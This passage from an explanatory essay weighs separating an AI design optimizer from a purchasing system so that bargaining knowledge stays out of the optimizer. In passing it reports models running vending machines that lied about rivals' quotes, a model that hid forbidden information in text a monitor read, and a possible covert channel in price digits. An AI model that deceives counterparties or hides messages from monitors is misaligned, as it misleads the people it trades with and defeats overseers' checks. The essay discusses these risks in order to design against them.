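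With this option, nobody has to know the slope, but not knowing it may cost the company the 2,800 dollars shown in the table. If the optimizer re-quotes, it gets from the market the information that was left out of its training. The training data may also leak this information if they include the company's past orders along with the prices, because the optimizer can look for a connection between the two. A system built on a language model starts the training with some information about haggling. Krueger and colleagues call hiding incentives through such off-line training "potentially brittle", because a later change to the training can reveal them.

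### Does separation only move the problem?

If the optimizer has no information about suppliers, the purchasing system needs it instead. With a sole supplier, the purchasing system may need a detailed model of that supplier. The company then has a second system containing everything that the builder wanted to keep out of the optimizer.

Supporters of separation can reply that this system has a narrower job. It doesn't design anything, and it can pass its results to the optimizer as a short table, which an auditor can compare with invoices. People can do the job instead, as they do in most companies now. The optimizer, whose designs may be too complicated for anyone to check in detail, stays near the bottom of Shah's scale, so engineers can trust their approval of its designs a little more. Garrabrant's clear line also becomes usable, because an inspector who finds a representation of a particular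 supplier inside the optimizer knows that something has gone wrong.

The reply works well when suppliers respond mainly to quantity. It is weaker when the purchasing system bargains, because invoices show what it paid but not how it got the price. A system that lies about a rival's quote, as some of the models running vending machines did, produces an invoice that looks like a good deal. An auditor would also have to read the system's messages to suppliers.

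Separation can also fail if the builder trains the two systems together to minimize the total bill. In the loan experiment, the first model learned to pass on forbidden information through text that a monitor was reading. A purchasing system could pass on information through prices, for example by using a price's last digit to show which supplier is desperate for work. Training the two systems separately and rounding the prices would make this harder.

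Some of the best moves in a negotiation are changes to the design. In the earlier bargaining example, a factory won't accept less than 80 dollars for a part, the buyer can manage without the part at a cost of 140, and they agree on 110. Suppose the optimizer could adapt the design to use a substitute part at a cost of 115 dollars. An optimizer given only prices would reject the substitute, because 115 is more than 110. But having the substitute available would strengthen the buyer's position, as the second source did in that example, and lower the price of the original part to 97.50. On 10,000 parts, that would save 125,000 dollars, minus the cost of testing the substitute.

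A purchasing employee could ask the optimizer for a substitute costing no more than $115 without saying why, and the optimizer could treat the limit as an ordinary engineering requirement. After enough such requests, though, it might learn that prices tend to fall whenever it finds an alternative, so someone would have to decide which requests are worth sending.
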